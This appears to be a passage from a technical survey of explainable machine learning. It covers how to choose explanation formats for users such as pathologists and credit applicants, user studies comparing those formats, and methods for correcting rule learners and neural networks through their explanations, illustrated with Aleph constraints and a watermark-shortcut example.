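Suppose a pathologist has to accept or reject the label pT3 and needs to know whether the model bases it on contact between tumour and fat. Step 3 eliminates maps and similar cases, leaving the rule and the near miss. A hospital could give rules to one group of pathologists and near misses to another, then count how often each group accepts correct labels and rejects wrong ones. The test needs many wrong labels, because if all the labels were correct, a format that persuaded people to accept everything would get a perfect score. The pathologist may also doubt whether t1 in the same scan is a tumour. The rule takes that as given, so an enlarged image of t1 would be more useful.

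A developer wants to know whether the model relies on the watermark. Maps of a few dozen pT3 scans should reveal this reliance, since the watermark is always in the same corner. A rule could hide it, because if a neural network supplies the fact is_tumor(t1) and has learned to look for the watermark, the rule will still read "contains a tumour that touches fat". For the test, the team could train some models on scans with the watermark and others on scans without it, and ask developers to tell them apart using only the explanations.

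A student who wants to know what distinguishes pT3 from other stages is asking about the disease, and the model is only a means of answering. The student would benefit from seeing scans A and B side by side, with the difference stated in words, along with some typical images of tumour and fat. The explanation has worked if students can then label new scans without help, and a later section covers experiments that test this. The student also needs the model to be right, so a pathologist should approve its rule first. If the model relies on a watermark, a faithful explanation is what the developer wants, but it would teach the student a false rule.

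Sometimes the list at step 3 is empty. For example, a patient who asks what the result means for treatment cannot learn this from any explanation of the classifier and needs to talk to a physician.

### What comparisons of formats have found

In the tumour example, the argument for using words is that the decision depends on a relation. Thaler and Schmid (2021), in *Explaining Machine Learned Relational Concepts in Visual Domains*, tested verbal explanations in an online experiment with 190 people. In an invented archaeological task, participants classified aerial views of ancient grave sites with the help of a machine-learning system. The two-by-two design varied whether they received verbal explanations and whether they received information about the system's errors. Participants who received explanations better understood which factors determined the classification, were more confident,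 and trusted the system more. They and the system together also performed better on new sites.

The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect. According to Schmid, a calculation made beforehand called for at least 171 participants. The study compared verbal explanations with no explanation, so it supports giving people a rule in a relational task but doesn't show that a rule works better than a map or a near miss. Because the domain was fictitious, the study also doesn't show how experts with years of experience would respond.

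Studies comparing textual and visual explanations give mixed results. In 2021, Szymanski and colleagues compared the two, taking users' expertise into account. According to *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), they found that lay users preferred the visual explanations but misread them more often than the textual ones.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations, attribution maps and a combination of the two in a clinical setting. When the AI's advice was wrong, people with only a written explanation did much worse than people with a map. An incoherent map can alert a user to a false prediction, but the written explanations gave no such warning. Combining text and map helped when the explanations were insightful. These results are a reason to show the pathologist the image next to the rule, with t1 and f1 outlined, so that they might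 notice a mistake in the facts behind the rule.

The user's familiarity with the subject also matters. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment with two prediction tasks, one about forest cover, in which participants had no expertise, and one about reoffending, in which the researchers considered them knowledgeable. This difference strongly affected how well each explanation method worked. A hospital that tests its explanations on students therefore cannot assume that pathologists will respond the same way.

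Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions participants had to answer. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the same question to test four explanation methods. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with one of four goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to identify the goal. Each person answered four questions per method, so each method received 400 answers, of which about 100 would be correct by guessing.

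| Explanation | Correct answers out of 400 | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 213 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps | 140 | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action in words | 115 | 3.50 |
| Attribution map | 91 | 3.23 |

Only the video helped people identify all four goals more often than they would by guessing. The reward forecast worked well mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, where 50.5% of answers were correct. That was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs. With the map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that the objects people consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to the network's output.

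These results do not rank the methods in general, because the question was about the agent's long-term aim. The map and the description of the next action concern a single move, while the other two methods, both of which Towers had helped to develop, are designed to show the future. If the question had been which ghost made the agent turn left, the map might have come first.

Choosing a format by asking people whether they like it is risky. Participants rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although it led to just over half as many correct answers. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on that description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The reward forecast ranked second in accuracy but last in the ratings.

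Two displays with much the same content can also differ in usefulness. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) displayed step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems in four ways. One display was ordinary text, and the other three were interactive, using highlighted text, lines resembling a computer program, or a diagram in which arrows connect the quantities. Each of the 125 undergraduates in the analysis used one display to check ten solutions, judging whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

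| Display | Correct verdict on the solution | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The figures for the wrong step are more informative than those for the verdict, because finding the step requires following the reasoning. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution incorrect would have scored 90% on the verdicts, more than any group did. The three interactive displays did not differ significantly from one another, and all of them added a problem summary and colour-coded quantities, so the arrows may not be what helped. The statistics also need checking, because Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic, 13.12, for three different outcomes, which is probably a copying error.

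In this experiment, a student can use the diagram to find a mistake in the language model's written argument, but not to find out whether that argument produced the model's answer. The experiment therefore doesn't address whether the model's explanation is faithful.

### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the question. When people choose their own questions, they ask ones that the explanation does not cover, and often answer them anyway. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how this happens and how a system might correct it.

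They trained a small neural network on real credit data and presented it as a system that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. It used six facts about each applicant. For an applicant called Alex, whose score was 31, they prepared three explanations. A feature importance chart showed how much each of Alex's current values had raised or lowered his score. A counterfactual showed the smallest changes that would lead to a better outcome. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how his score would move if one value changed and the others stayed the same. Here is what a reader can properly work out from each:

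| Question | Importance chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors had the biggest impact on Alex's score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did his current value for a given factor help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value raise or lower his score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could he change to reach a score of 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. Participants saw one explanation at a time, used it to answer all four questions, and described how they reached their answers. They generally read what was displayed correctly. When an explanation did not contain the answer, they rarely noticed, and instead worked one out from their own assumptions. All nine ranked the factors by the shape of the ICE curves. Seven assumed that the factors in the counterfactual were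 the most important. Four used the importance chart to decide whether raising a value would help, reasoning that a factor with a negative contribution must be too low.

An invented example shows why that reasoning fails. Suppose the model deducts (n − 4)² points from an applicant with n loans, and the chart compares everyone with a typical applicant who has four. Alex has six loans and Bea has two, so the chart shows −4 for both. One more loan would increase Alex's deduction from 4 to 9, lowering his score by 5 points, but would reduce Bea's from 4 to 1, raising her score by 3. The −4 therefore doesn't indicate whether another loan would raise or lower an applicant's score. Alex's ICE curve for on-time payments, meanwhile, might be the steepest of all, but if his payment record is typical, that curve doesn't help explain why his score differs from a typical applicant's.

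Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when someone asks a question that depends on details of its calculation that it hides. The term comes from leaky abstractions in software engineering. The same chart can be adequate for one question and leaky for another.

In the second part of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which gave them all the information they had been missing. Many still relied on one favourite and used it to interpret the others. One participant had ranked the factors by the ICE curves, found that the importance chart seemed to agree, and concluded that the curves were a valid way to rank them. Another could not make sense of the importance chart and kept using the curves.

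Next, participants used a chatbot in which a language model interpreted their questions and chose an explanation method, while conventional programs did the calculations. They found information more easily but often kept their mistaken ideas. One participant read about feature importance but still thought the important factors were the ones in the counterfactual. The chatbot had given a suitable explanation but had not pointed out how the participant had misread the earlier one.

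The Explanation Navigator adds that correction. Its designers wrote notes on each explanation method's purpose, workings and limits. When a user asks a question, a language model checks it against the notes for the explanation on the screen. The system answers if that explanation covers the question. Otherwise, it displays the reason the explanation cannot answer the question, followed by an explanation that can. Someone who tries to rank factors by ICE curves would learn that a curve shows the effect of changing a value, not the contribution of the current value, and would then see the importance chart. The design draws on research about refutation texts, which correct a misconception by naming it, explaining the error and supplying an alternative.

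Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people in a two-by-three design. Participants saw either importance charts or ICE curves, and each format had three groups. The first group received only the explanation and a brief note on what it communicates. The second could also ask a chatbot questions, and was told when a question was out of scope. The third used the full Navigator, which added a complementary explanation. Participants with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

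| Condition | Importance chart | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Scope stated | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Scope stated and complementary explanation added | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full system raised accuracy on the questions that could be answered, from 67.6% to 80.4% for the importance chart and by 13.4 percentage points for the ICE curves, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. Longer exposure may explain part of the improvement over the explanation alone, since participants who saw only the explanation finished in about 10 minutes and the others took about 16. It cannot explain much of the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took almost equally long. Xuan and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 49.3% for the importance chart alone, while their separate results imply about 44%, but the gain from the full system is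 about 27 points either way.

No group in the online study received complementary explanations without a statement of scope, so the finding that a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot is not enough comes only from the nine interviews. Even with the full system, participants failed to recognize about a third of the unanswerable questions for the importance chart and two fifths for the ICE curves. These results concern lay people and credit decisions, and experts may make different mistakes.

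The same approach could help the pathologist who has a map of Scan A and asks whether contact matters. The system would reply that the map shows which areas affected the score, and that it would look the same whether or not the model required contact. It would then display the rule and Scan B. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limitation in advance, because users would have to work out which ones matter to them. They do recommend testing explanations with some questions that an explanation can't answer. The hospital should do this at step 4, because a test limited to what the map displays would not detect a pathologist who mistakenly thinks the map shows whether contact matters.

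Telling users the limits of an explanation can make them like it less. Participants rated the importance chart as less detailed when the chatbot only told them the chart's limits than when they had no chatbot. The full Navigator removed this disadvantage. A company that relies on satisfaction scores might remove a statement of limits that was helping its users.

### One format or several

Kacper Sokol, one of the Navigator's designers, and Peter Flach argued for varied explanations in their 2020 paper *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. Schmid and Wrede agree, and add that a system can adapt to different needs only if it can explain things in different ways. The most direct support comes from the credit study, where four ordinary questions were not covered by any of the three explanations. In the online experiment, 77.5% of the questions people typed went beyond the explanation on the screen.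 That share is probably higher than it would be in normal use, because participants had to keep asking until they reached the minimum, and a language model did the counting.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews several user studies with mixed results on overload, the usual objection to giving people more explanation. In one with 100 participants, larger explanations with more repetition slowed people down and left them less satisfied. In another, 36 people with varied expertise preferred too many explanations to too few. A third, with 70 people, found no significant difference in task performance between those given a lot of information and those given little. Long explanations can clearly be tiresome, but these studies do not establish that extra information makes people less accurate. In the dashboard interviews, participants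 used additional explanations to confirm conclusions that were already wrong, which suggests a more serious problem than overload.

Explanations that disagree are useful to some people and confusing to others. Schmid and Wrede note that LIME can highlight different areas depending on how it divides an image into patches, and they treat such inconsistency as a sign that the explanations are not faithful. A developer can use two methods to look for this inconsistency. A patient or a credit applicant cannot tell which explanation is at fault and may ignore one of them, like the participant who gave up on the importance chart.

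Another reason to offer fewer formats is that they take less work to maintain. With three user groups and four formats, there are up to twelve combinations to test. Each format also needs its own software, wording and notes on scope, and Xuan and colleagues had to write such notes for the particular model, data and methods they used. An interactive learner adds to the work because it changes with every correction, so an explanation that was faithful last month may no longer be. A rule learner needs less upkeep because its verbal explanations and near misses come from the same rules and change with them. None of these studies measured how much work it takes to maintain several formats, so how much weight to give this reason is a matter of judgement.

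Some researchers would replace the collection of formats with a conversation. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) argues that fixed explanations fail partly because they do not allow for how little most users know about machine learning, and that experts are poor at estimating what lay people know. In a conversation, users can show what they have not understood. The 2025 review cites a study in which non-experts were unhappy with static explanations and wanted to ask questions in ordinary language. But a chatbot still needs explanation methods to draw on, because otherwise a language model would have to make up reasons for another model's decision. The Navigator, for example, looks like a single interface to its users but depends on several methods.

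A system that can produce several explanations therefore need not display them all at once. For people who always have the same task, such as Zhou's students looking for a wrong step, one well-tested display is enough, and extra formats would only add work. When users' questions vary, the evidence favours displaying one explanation and adding another when the user asks about something it doesn't cover. Schmid and Wrede suggest that either the system or the user could choose the format, but warn that an automatic selector may itself be a black box that needs explaining. Users' preferences are a poor guide to the choice, since they matched accuracy only weakly in the Ms. Pacman experiment. In the tumour system, the pathologist could start with the rule beside the outlined scan and get a near miss on asking what would have changed the label. The attribution maps would stay in the developer's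 tools.

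## Correcting a rule learner through its explanations

A pathologist who reads the rule beside the outlined scan may disagree with it. Schmid and Finzel turn that disagreement into an instruction to the learner:

1. Aleph learns rules from labelled scans, and the system uses them to classify a scan.
2. The pathologist asks why, and the system turns the proof into a sentence.
3. The pathologist accepts or corrects the label and, separately, marks any part of the reason that is wrong or missing.
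4. The system translates the mark into a constraint, a requirement that every future rule must meet.
5. Aleph searches again, using the same examples, any corrected label and the new constraint.

Earlier interactive ILP systems accepted more limited feedback from users. *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) describes two approaches from the 1990s, neither of which let users point to the faulty condition in a rule. In De Raedt and colleagues' approach, users judged whether a rule was correct, and the learner searched for another if they said no. Bergadano and colleagues asked users for a counterexample, which they had to invent themselves.

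### Adding and removing conditions

In the earlier example, Aleph had only Scan A and healthy tissue to learn from, and its rule was too general:

```
pT3(A) :- contains_tissue(A,B), is_tumor(B).
```

In Aleph, the pathologist's correction, that the tumour must also touch fat, can take this form:

```
false :- hypothesis(pT3(_), Body, _),
         \+ ( in(Body, is_tumor(T)), in(Body, touches(X,Y)),
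              in(Body, is_fat(F)), X == T, Y == F ).
```

This constraint rejects any rule for pT3 unless its conditions say that a tumour touches fat. The term hypothesis(...) retrieves the rule that Aleph is considering, and in(Body,...) looks for a condition on the rule's right side. "\+" means "not", and "==" checks that two conditions use the same variable, so that the tissue touching the fat is the tumour.

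The constraint applies to the wording of the rule. A negative example instead restricts which scans a rule may accept, and the learner can use any wording that excludes them. Aleph can still extend a refused rule. It starts from "contains a tumour", adds touches(B,C) and is_fat(C), and arrives at the contact rule without being given Scan B.

A rule can also be too specific. Suppose that the collection grows to include several pT3 scans, in all of which the tumour touches both muscle and fat. Someone then enters Scan C, where the tumour touches fat but no muscle, and labels it "not pT3" by mistake. To keep Scan C out, Aleph adds two conditions:

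```
pT3(A) :- contains_tissue(A,B), is_tumor(B), touches(B,C), is_fat(C),
          touches(B,D), is_muscle(D).
```

The pathologist strikes out the contact with muscle, which becomes a shorter constraint:

```
false :- hypothesis(pT3(_), Body, _), in(Body, is_muscle(_)).
```

This one tells Aleph to refuse any rule for pT3 that mentions muscle. That leaves the contact rule, which accepts Scan C and so contradicts the scan's label. The outcome depends on Aleph's noise setting, the number of negative examples that a rule may accept. If the setting allows one, Aleph keeps the contact rule, and Scan C is the only contradiction, which is a good reason to check its label. If the setting is zero, Aleph must also refuse the contact rule. Unless it finds another way to exclude Scan C, it then stores the pT3 scans one by one as exceptions.

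Sometimes the pathologist wants to loosen a condition rather than delete it. If a rule requires at least five millimetres of contact with fat, it may be better to lower the threshold to one millimetre.

### Rejecting a reason with an invented case

Some experts can see that a reason is wrong but can't say what should replace it. *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (Müller, März and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which experts only have to untick a box to reject a reason. The system inspects cast metal parts. A neural network marks the flaws in a photograph, and a program describes each flaw by its size, elongation and distance from the centre. The rule learner Aleph then learns which combinations of these properties make a part "defective" rather than tolerable. The inspector sees the classification and the reasons for it, with a box beside each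 reason.

If the inspector accepts the classification and the reasons, the system adds the part to the training data with its predicted label. If the inspector rejects the classification, the system adds the part with the opposite label, and Aleph learns again. If the classification is right but a reason is wrong, the system creates an artificial part that has exactly the properties named in that reason and gives it the opposite label.

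In the tumour example, the invented case would be a scan that contains only a tumour, labelled "not pT3". The rule "contains a tumour" accepts this scan and loses points for it. The contact rule does not accept it, because it contains no fat. The presence rule, which wrongly requires only that tumour and fat be in the same scan, doesn't accept it either, so it loses no points. Rejecting the reason "contains a tumour" therefore removes only that explanation, while naming contact as the missing condition would also remove the presence rule.

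The penalty is also mild, because Müller and colleagues ran Aleph with a noise setting of 10, which let it keep a rule even if the rule accepted an invented part. This protects the system from an inspector's mistake, but it also means that unticking one item may have no effect.

The method covers only reasons for the class that the rules describe, which here is "defective". The system classifies a part as tolerable when no rule for "defective" applies to it. If an inspector agrees that a part is tolerable but rejects the stated reason, this shows only that the rules are incomplete, and the system needs more data to complete them.

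Aleph learned three rules in under ten seconds, which is fast enough to retrain while somebody is working. The rules were 98% accurate, but the researchers had assigned the labels for the 86 parts "more-or-less arbitrarily", so the figure is little evidence of how well the rules would work for inspecting real parts. It also does not measure whether feedback helps, and Müller and colleagues left the user study for later.

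### How much a correction tells the learner

Suppose Aleph has 20 candidate literals, each of which a rule may include or leave out. That makes 2^20 possible rule bodies, or 1,048,576. A pathologist who decides whether five of the literals belong in the rule reduces this to 2^15, or 32,768. This 32-fold reduction amounts to five bits of information, whereas one noiseless yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average.

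The calculation assumes that the right rule is among the candidates, that all of them are equally likely at the start, and that the pathologist makes no mistakes. It also treats every combination of literals as a different rule. But many combinations mean the same thing or make no sense, such as is_fat(C) with nothing to connect C to the scan, so the real saving is smaller.

A single label can provide as much information as the pathologist's five decisions, but on average it provides much less. Take a new scan in which 15 of the 20 literals are true and five are false. If its label is pT3, no correct rule can include any of the five false literals, so this label also leaves 2^15 bodies. But only one in 32 of the original bodies would accept that scan, so the label is much more likely to be "not pT3", which removes just that one in 32. Averaged over both outcomes, the label provides about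 0.2 bits, and it would take around 25 equally informative labels to match the pathologist's five decisions.

When a person judges a single literal in a rule, the learner gains one bit, no more than it would from the best possible label. The advantage is that nobody has to find the scan that such a label would require. A hospital may have no scan showing a tumour and fat that don't touch, but a pathologist can still say that contact is necessary.

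*Popper*, the ILP system in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), tests a candidate program and turns each failure into constraints on the remaining search. If the presence rule wrongly accepts Scan B, every more general rule will too, so the system can discard them all without testing them. This speeds up the search, but it adds no knowledge about tumours beyond what the labels already contain.

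### Guarantees for an ideal expert

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) explained this advantage mathematically in *Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*. Their learner explains each prediction by pointing to an earlier case, as in "pT3, like Scan A". When the prediction is wrong, the expert gives the correct label and names a feature that distinguishes the two cases, such as contact between tumour and fat.

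The theory assumes that all cases fall into m groups, unknown to the learner, and that the cases within a group share a label. The feature must also separate whole groups. For example, if the expert names contact with fat, every scan in Scan A's group must have it and no scan in the other group can have it. Under these assumptions, the learner makes at most m² mistakes in total.

The proof counts new rules and added conditions. The learner keeps a rule for each earlier case it uses for comparison, and each rule starts with no conditions. Whenever a rule leads to a wrong prediction, the learner adds the expert's feature to it as a condition. Every case in the rule's own group still satisfies the rule, so the learner needs a new rule only when it sees a case from a new group, which happens at most m times. Each added condition excludes every case in at least one other group, so no rule gains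 more than m − 1 conditions. The total is therefore at most m + m(m − 1), or m².

With four groups, the learner makes at most 16 mistakes, whether the expert chooses from 20 features or 20 million. But with labels alone, a learner that has to find the one relevant feature among n can be forced into about log₂ n mistakes, so the number grows as features are added.

The assumption about whole groups is hard to satisfy, because the expert is looking at two scans and must name a difference that holds for scans not on the screen. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) allowed the expert to make errors and still obtained mistake bounds that do not depend on the number of features, but that grow with the square of the number of exceptions. Sabato (2023) reduced this to linear growth. None of these theorems can establish how often a real pathologist would break the assumption.

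Experts also rarely correct everything they see. *Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta, 2017) studies a learner that shows an expert a few parts of a larger prediction, and the expert either accepts them all or fixes one. Because the expert chooses what to fix, the feedback is not the random sample of errors that the usual guarantees require. Dasgupta proves guarantees for this setting, which suggests that a pathologist could correct a long explanation one condition at a time.

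### Tests on tissue data and on files

The experimental evidence for correcting rule learners is much weaker than the theory. Schmid and Finzel first tried their constraints on a small artificial dataset with wrong labels they had planted. The constraints removed false positives, cases that the rules wrongly accepted. They could also lengthen the search, because Aleph had to reject short rules it would otherwise have chosen. Because Schmid and Finzel had planted the errors, they knew which constraints would undo them. The test therefore shows that a correct constraint can overcome bad labels, but not that physicians would supply one.

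Schmid and Finzel announced a larger evaluation. *Human-Centered Explanations* (Finzel, 2024), a review of the three-year project that included this work, gives conclusions about corrections but no measurements. Finzel found that corrections improve a model in certain cases, "although probably limited in number". They help most when a single constraint can filter out all the noise in a dataset, because the expert then doesn't have to correct case after case. Even a constraint that doesn't improve the model can be useful for debugging, because it lets an expert see what the learner would do without a suspicious condition.

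Dare2Del, the assistant for digital clutter, has had more testing with people. It learns rules for which files are irrelevant, and *Please delete that! Why should I?* (Siebers and Schmid, 2019) describes how it turns those rules into verbal explanations at several levels of detail. Office files suit this kind of learner because some of the rules are fixed and others are a matter of taste. For example, invoices must be kept for ten years, but a user may be happy to delete the PDF of a presentation when the PowerPoint file still exists (*Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration*, 2022). A user can reasonably correct the rule about PDFs, but the system should not let anyone change the ten-year rule.

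The same article reports three experiments, with 61, 33 and 73 participants. In the first, psychology students archived 36 theses in an invented university library system and responded to Dare2Del's suggestions for deleting files. In all three experiments, explanations affected whether people accepted the suggestions. To trust the system, people also had to be able to check that the explanations were true. The researchers had hoped that deleting a file would help people forget its contents, but found no clear evidence of this.

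Accepting more suggestions is an improvement only if the suggestions are good. The experiments varied whether people saw explanations and could verify them, but not whether people could correct them, so they don't show whether Dare2Del learns better rules from corrected explanations. Five administrative employees of a large company used a restricted version for a month on a copy of their own files and gave generally positive feedback. This is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to settle that question.

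### Corrections that reach too far

Suppose Dare2Del suggests deleting a PDF because the PowerPoint file exists. The user has sent that PDF to a client and wants to keep it, so she marks the reason as wrong. Her correction is only about this file, but if the system turns it into a constraint on all rules, it will stop suggesting hundreds of other PDFs that she would gladly delete.

The same can happen inside a single class. If some pT3 tumours could be recognised by a sign other than contact with fat, the learner would need a second rule for them, but the constraint that every pT3 rule must mention contact would block it. Finzel warns about corrections like this, which contradict a part of the model that other cases depend on.

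Argument-based machine learning limits the reach of a correction by attaching it to one case. Martin Možina, Jure Žabkar and Ivan Bratko presented the approach in *Argument Based Machine Learning* (2007). An expert can say that a case has its label "because of" certain features or "despite" others. If the pathologist says that Scan A is pT3 because its tumour touches fat, the learner must cover Scan A with a rule that includes that contact. It may cover other pT3 scans with different rules. A "despite" argument prevents the learner from using a feature as the reason for that case's label.

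Their program extends CN2, a rule learner that works on tables, so contact would need its own column. The program also helps the expert find a good argument. It picks out a case that its rules keep misclassifying and prompts the expert for the reason behind the label. If the pathologist answers "because it contains a tumour", the program looks for a case that fits the argument but has a different label, and shows Scan B. The pathologist then notices that the argument left out the contact with fat, and adds it. Like TEIRESIAS, the procedure narrows the expert's task, here to explaining how two cases differ.

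A simpler safeguard for Dare2Del would be to ask the user after each correction whether it applies only to this file or to all files like it. Before the user confirms, a system with a rule learner could also list the other files whose classification would change.

### Corrections that are wrong

In the example with 20 literals, a pathologist who wrongly rules out is_fat(C) still halves the search space, but also removes the right rule from it, and more scans cannot bring that rule back. Aleph will look for the best remaining rule, which may rely on whatever happens to accompany fat in the training data. If an expert is right about each literal 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so nearly one set of corrections in four would exclude the right rule.

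Probabilistic relational learners can treat a correction as evidence to weigh against the data. Odom, Natarajan and colleagues (2015) did this in *Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning*. Their advice looks like a rule, for example "if a tumour touches fat, prefer the label pT3", and applies to every case that meets its conditions. The model predicts a probability, and training adjusts the prediction for each case in small steps, each in the direction of

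```
α·(y − p) + (1 − α)·(n_for − n_against)
```

Here y is the recorded label (1 for pT3, 0 otherwise), p is the model's current probability of pT3, and n_for and n_against count the pieces of advice for and against that label. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the data count compared with the advice.

Scan C touches fat but carries the mistaken label "not pT3". If p is 0.5 and α is 0.5, the sum is 0.5·(−0.5) + 0.5·1, or 0.25, so the probability of pT3 goes up despite the wrong label. With α at 0.9, the sum is −0.35, and the probability goes down. But a high α also protects the model from bad advice. If a correctly labelled pT3 scan has one piece of advice against pT3, and α is 0.9, the two terms balance when p is about 0.89, so the model still gives the right answer. Choosing α well requires some idea of whether the labels or the expert are more reliable, and in medicine the same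 people often supply both.

Asking for advice at the right moment also reduces waste. In Odom and Natarajan's *Actively Interacting with Experts* (2016), the learner finds the kinds of cases it is most uncertain about and asks the expert about those. The learner in *One-Shot Induction of Generalized Logical Concepts via Human Guidance* (2019) sees only one or a few examples. Advice collected before learning starts is often irrelevant, so this learner asks which constraints from a prepared library matter for the concept at hand. Kumaraswamy, Ramanan and colleagues, in *Interactive Transfer Learning in Relational Domains*, let an expert refine knowledge that a program carries over from an unrelated domain, and report that this guidance reduces the search. Guidance shortens a search when it lets the program skip whole families of rules, but lengthens it, as in Schmid and Finzel's test, when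 the program still has to build those rules before rejecting them.

### Corrections the learner cannot express

A pathologist might object that the tumour in a scan lies against the fat without having grown into it. If the background knowledge includes the predicate `touches` but not `grows_into`, the system cannot express this objection as a constraint and can only record that the rule is wrong. Someone has to define `grows_into` and compute it for every scan, which may mean retraining the neural network that reads the images.

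In the casting inspection, an inspector would naturally say that a scratch is tolerable and a hole is not, but the system has no predicates for scratches and holes. Its closest predicate describes how elongated a flaw is. Müller and colleagues suggest that the neural network could learn to name the kinds of flaw, or that the ILP program could learn definitions for them, which inspectors could then accept or reject like any other reason. Correcting a rule also doesn't fix a wrong fact. If the network has drawn the edge of a flaw in the wrong place, the inspector needs a tool for editing the outline, which Müller and colleagues propose as another extension.

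Language models might help with vocabulary, since they can relate an expert's own words to the available predicates. Recent work has begun to combine them with rule learning. In *ALBI* (2026), a language model proposes a rule and a Prolog program tests it on the examples. If the rule fails, the model tries again using a verdict of "too general" or "too specific", the number of errors, some of the misclassified cases and hints about which literals might distinguish them.

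ALBI solved all 30 standard test problems with each of three language models, after 1.4 to 1.7 attempts on average. Meaningful predicate names might have helped the models, so the researchers also replaced these with meaningless ones. ALBI still solved every problem but needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many attempts. Popper, which uses no language model, also solved every problem, so ALBI could not be more accurate than Popper on these tests. ALBI does not yet handle noisy examples or invent predicates.

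The critic in ALBI is a program that can check a rule only against the labels. Given Scan A and healthy tissue, it would accept the rule "contains a tumour". A pathologist could replace the program with few changes to the loop, because feedback such as "too general: the tumour must touch fat" fits the same slot in the prompt. The language model could fail to follow this feedback unless the system also turned it into a constraint for Prolog to check. The model could also misread "grown into" as "touches", so the pathologist should see the constraint in plain English and confirm it before the search begins.

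## Correcting a neural network or language model through its explanations

A pathologist can tell Aleph to stop using muscle because the word appears in its rules. Users of EluciDebug could change a word's importance directly only because its simple classifier kept a separate number for each word. A neural network that relies on a watermark has no separate rule or number to change, since many of the weights that respond to the watermark also respond to tumour and fat. Users therefore have to correct it through training, by penalising it for using the wrong reasons, adding training cases, or giving feedback on named concepts if the network's design includes them.

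### A penalty on the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the inputs that should not matter, such as the pixels of the watermark. They then train the network to make this total as small as possible:

```
L =   Σ_n Σ_k  −y_nk · log(ŷ_nk)                        right answers
    + λ1 · Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log(ŷ_nk) )²    right reasons
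    + λ2 · Σ_i θ_i²                                     small weights
```

Here n is a case, k a possible label and d an input, such as one pixel. The value y_nk is 1 if k is the correct label for case n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives that label. The first line is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the second line, x_nd is the value of input d in case n, and A_nd is 1 if the person marked that input as irrelevant and 0 if not. The symbol ∂/∂x_nd stands for the input gradient, which measures how much the log probabilities change when the input changes slightly. The second line therefore penalizes sensitivity only to the marked inputs. The third line penalizes large network weights θ_i, and λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the penalties in the second and third lines.

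Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two lines are about equally large. Developers usually choose such a strength by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but that fails here because the held-out scans carry the watermark too.

They tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits. The researchers knew where the squares were and set A accordingly, so no person had looked at an explanation.

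The method assumes that the gradient faithfully describes the network's behaviour, so that changing one changes the other. A small model shows when the method works.

### Two features and a penalty

Suppose a hospital has 100 scans, half of them labelled pT3. For each scan, a program records whether the tumour touches fat and whether there is a watermark. The program makes mistakes in detecting contact, so contact matches the label on only 80 scans, while the watermark matches it on 90.

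| Contact | Watermark | pT3 | Not pT3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 9 |
| No | Yes | 9 | 4 |
| No | No | 1 | 36 |

A logistic model gives each feature a weight and turns the sum into a probability p that the scan is pT3:

```
z = w1·contact + w2·watermark
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Each feature counts as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the model outputs pT3 when z is positive. A constant term would be zero because the table is symmetrical. Ordinary training gives w1 = ln(80/20) = 1.39 and w2 = ln(90/10) = 2.20. The watermark has the larger weight, so its value determines the output whenever the two features disagree.

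Suppose the hospital now uses the model at a clinic whose scanner prints no watermark. Then z is either 1.39 − 2.20 or −1.39 − 2.20. Both are negative, so the model never outputs pT3. If half the clinic's scans are pT3, the model is right half the time.

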